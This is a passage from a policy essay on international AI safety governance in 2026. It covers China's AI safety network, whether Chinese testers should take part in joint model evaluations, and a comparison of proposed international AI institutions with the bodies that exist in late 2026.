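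Foreign institutes have had some contact with CnAISDA's members. The UK institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for more than 70 people. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, according to a notice from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The notice does not identify anyone from a foreign safety institute.

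China has also been building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to set it up, probably in Shanghai. It promises to help countries develop AI, which is what most governments asked for in Geneva. But no Western country signed, and few African ones did. Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

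### Should Chinese testers join the technical work?

The best reason to involve them is that Chinese open-weight models are close to the leading ones. In the UK institute's 2026 tests, two of these models trailed closed frontier models by four to seven months in hacking ability. The gap could differ in biology, and leading American companies have released stronger models since the summer.

Even so, a few months is a small lead for a country with so much more computing power. The UN panel found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers are working around the shortage.

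Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a warning is most useful before then. British and American testers, for example, wrote their July report on Kimi K3's weak safeguards before the public could download the model. A Chinese institute that the testers trusted and Moonshot AI listened to could have pressed the company to fix the safeguards or delay releasing the weights.

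There are good reasons for caution, though. The Beijing Academy is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to it. The China Center for Information Industry Development does work for the military industry. A method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities could help either of them, or the developers they advise, build stronger systems. Because CnAISDA's relationship to the state is vague, partners could not be sure who else would read what they sent.

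Full membership of the Network would also be hard to arrange for China. The Network left China out at the start, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), and the US institute says it takes part to counter "authoritarian influence". The other members would gain little if the US left because China had joined.

A better first step would be for both sides to test the same open-weight model separately, using published tasks, and compare the scores. Each could run the model on its own computers, so neither would have to reveal secrets. The Network's exercises showed that such comparisons can expose faults in the testing, which are worth finding before an emergency in which the two governments have to interpret each other's results. The exercise should exclude unpublished elicitation methods and tests for biological weapons.

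### What the institutions proposed in 2023 would have done

In July 2023, before any safety institute existed, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that the world might need. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement, as the UN's climate panel does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, somewhat like the physics laboratory CERN brings researchers and resources together. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop AI or buy access to it for countries that the market serves badly.

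The paper divides this work into eight functions. By December 2026 governments had covered some of them well and others hardly at all.

| Function | Who performs it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support safety research | Individual institutes, and pooled funds such as the Alignment Project |
| Build consensus on risks and opportunities | The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel |
| Develop frontier AI | Companies, with no international public body |
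| Give more countries access to AI | Mostly companies, including Chinese developers of open-weight models |
| Set safety standards | The Network for testing methods, and global committees for formal standards |
| Help countries apply standards | The Network's guidance and the UK institute's free software, in part |
| Monitor compliance | The EU AI Office inside the EU, and no body worldwide |
| Control inputs such as chips | National export controls |

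Of the proposals, the scientific commission came closest to happening, and two versions of it now exist. The Alignment Project does part of the proposed safety project's job, but it funds scattered teams without giving them a shared laboratory. The Network does only a small part of the proposed standards body's job, because it issues guidance without setting the results a model must achieve.

The biggest gap is in checking compliance, which Ho and colleagues say could be done at several levels. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could check that each country has good rules and enforces them, as the UN's aviation agency does for airlines. At the most intrusive level, inspectors could visit large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Governments could also refuse to import AI from countries that failed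 the checks, as they can ban flights from countries with poor aviation safety.

At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI companies proposed a common standards framework and asked to share some of the oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. Otherwise, the companies would have a large say in the rules for judging their own products.

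The third guardrail in the Manchester Compact points to the same gap, but Burnham has not said who would appoint the independent experts or what they could do about a bad result. Self-reporting is probably the most the United States will accept soon. It would still be useful if countries agreed on what to report and let technical staff from a few institutes ask questions about the reports.

Ho and colleagues also warned that starting with a small club of like-minded countries, though it speeds up decisions, may make it harder to bring in others later. The Network agreed quickly on testing methods. China had no part in writing them and now has its own evaluation initiative to promote.
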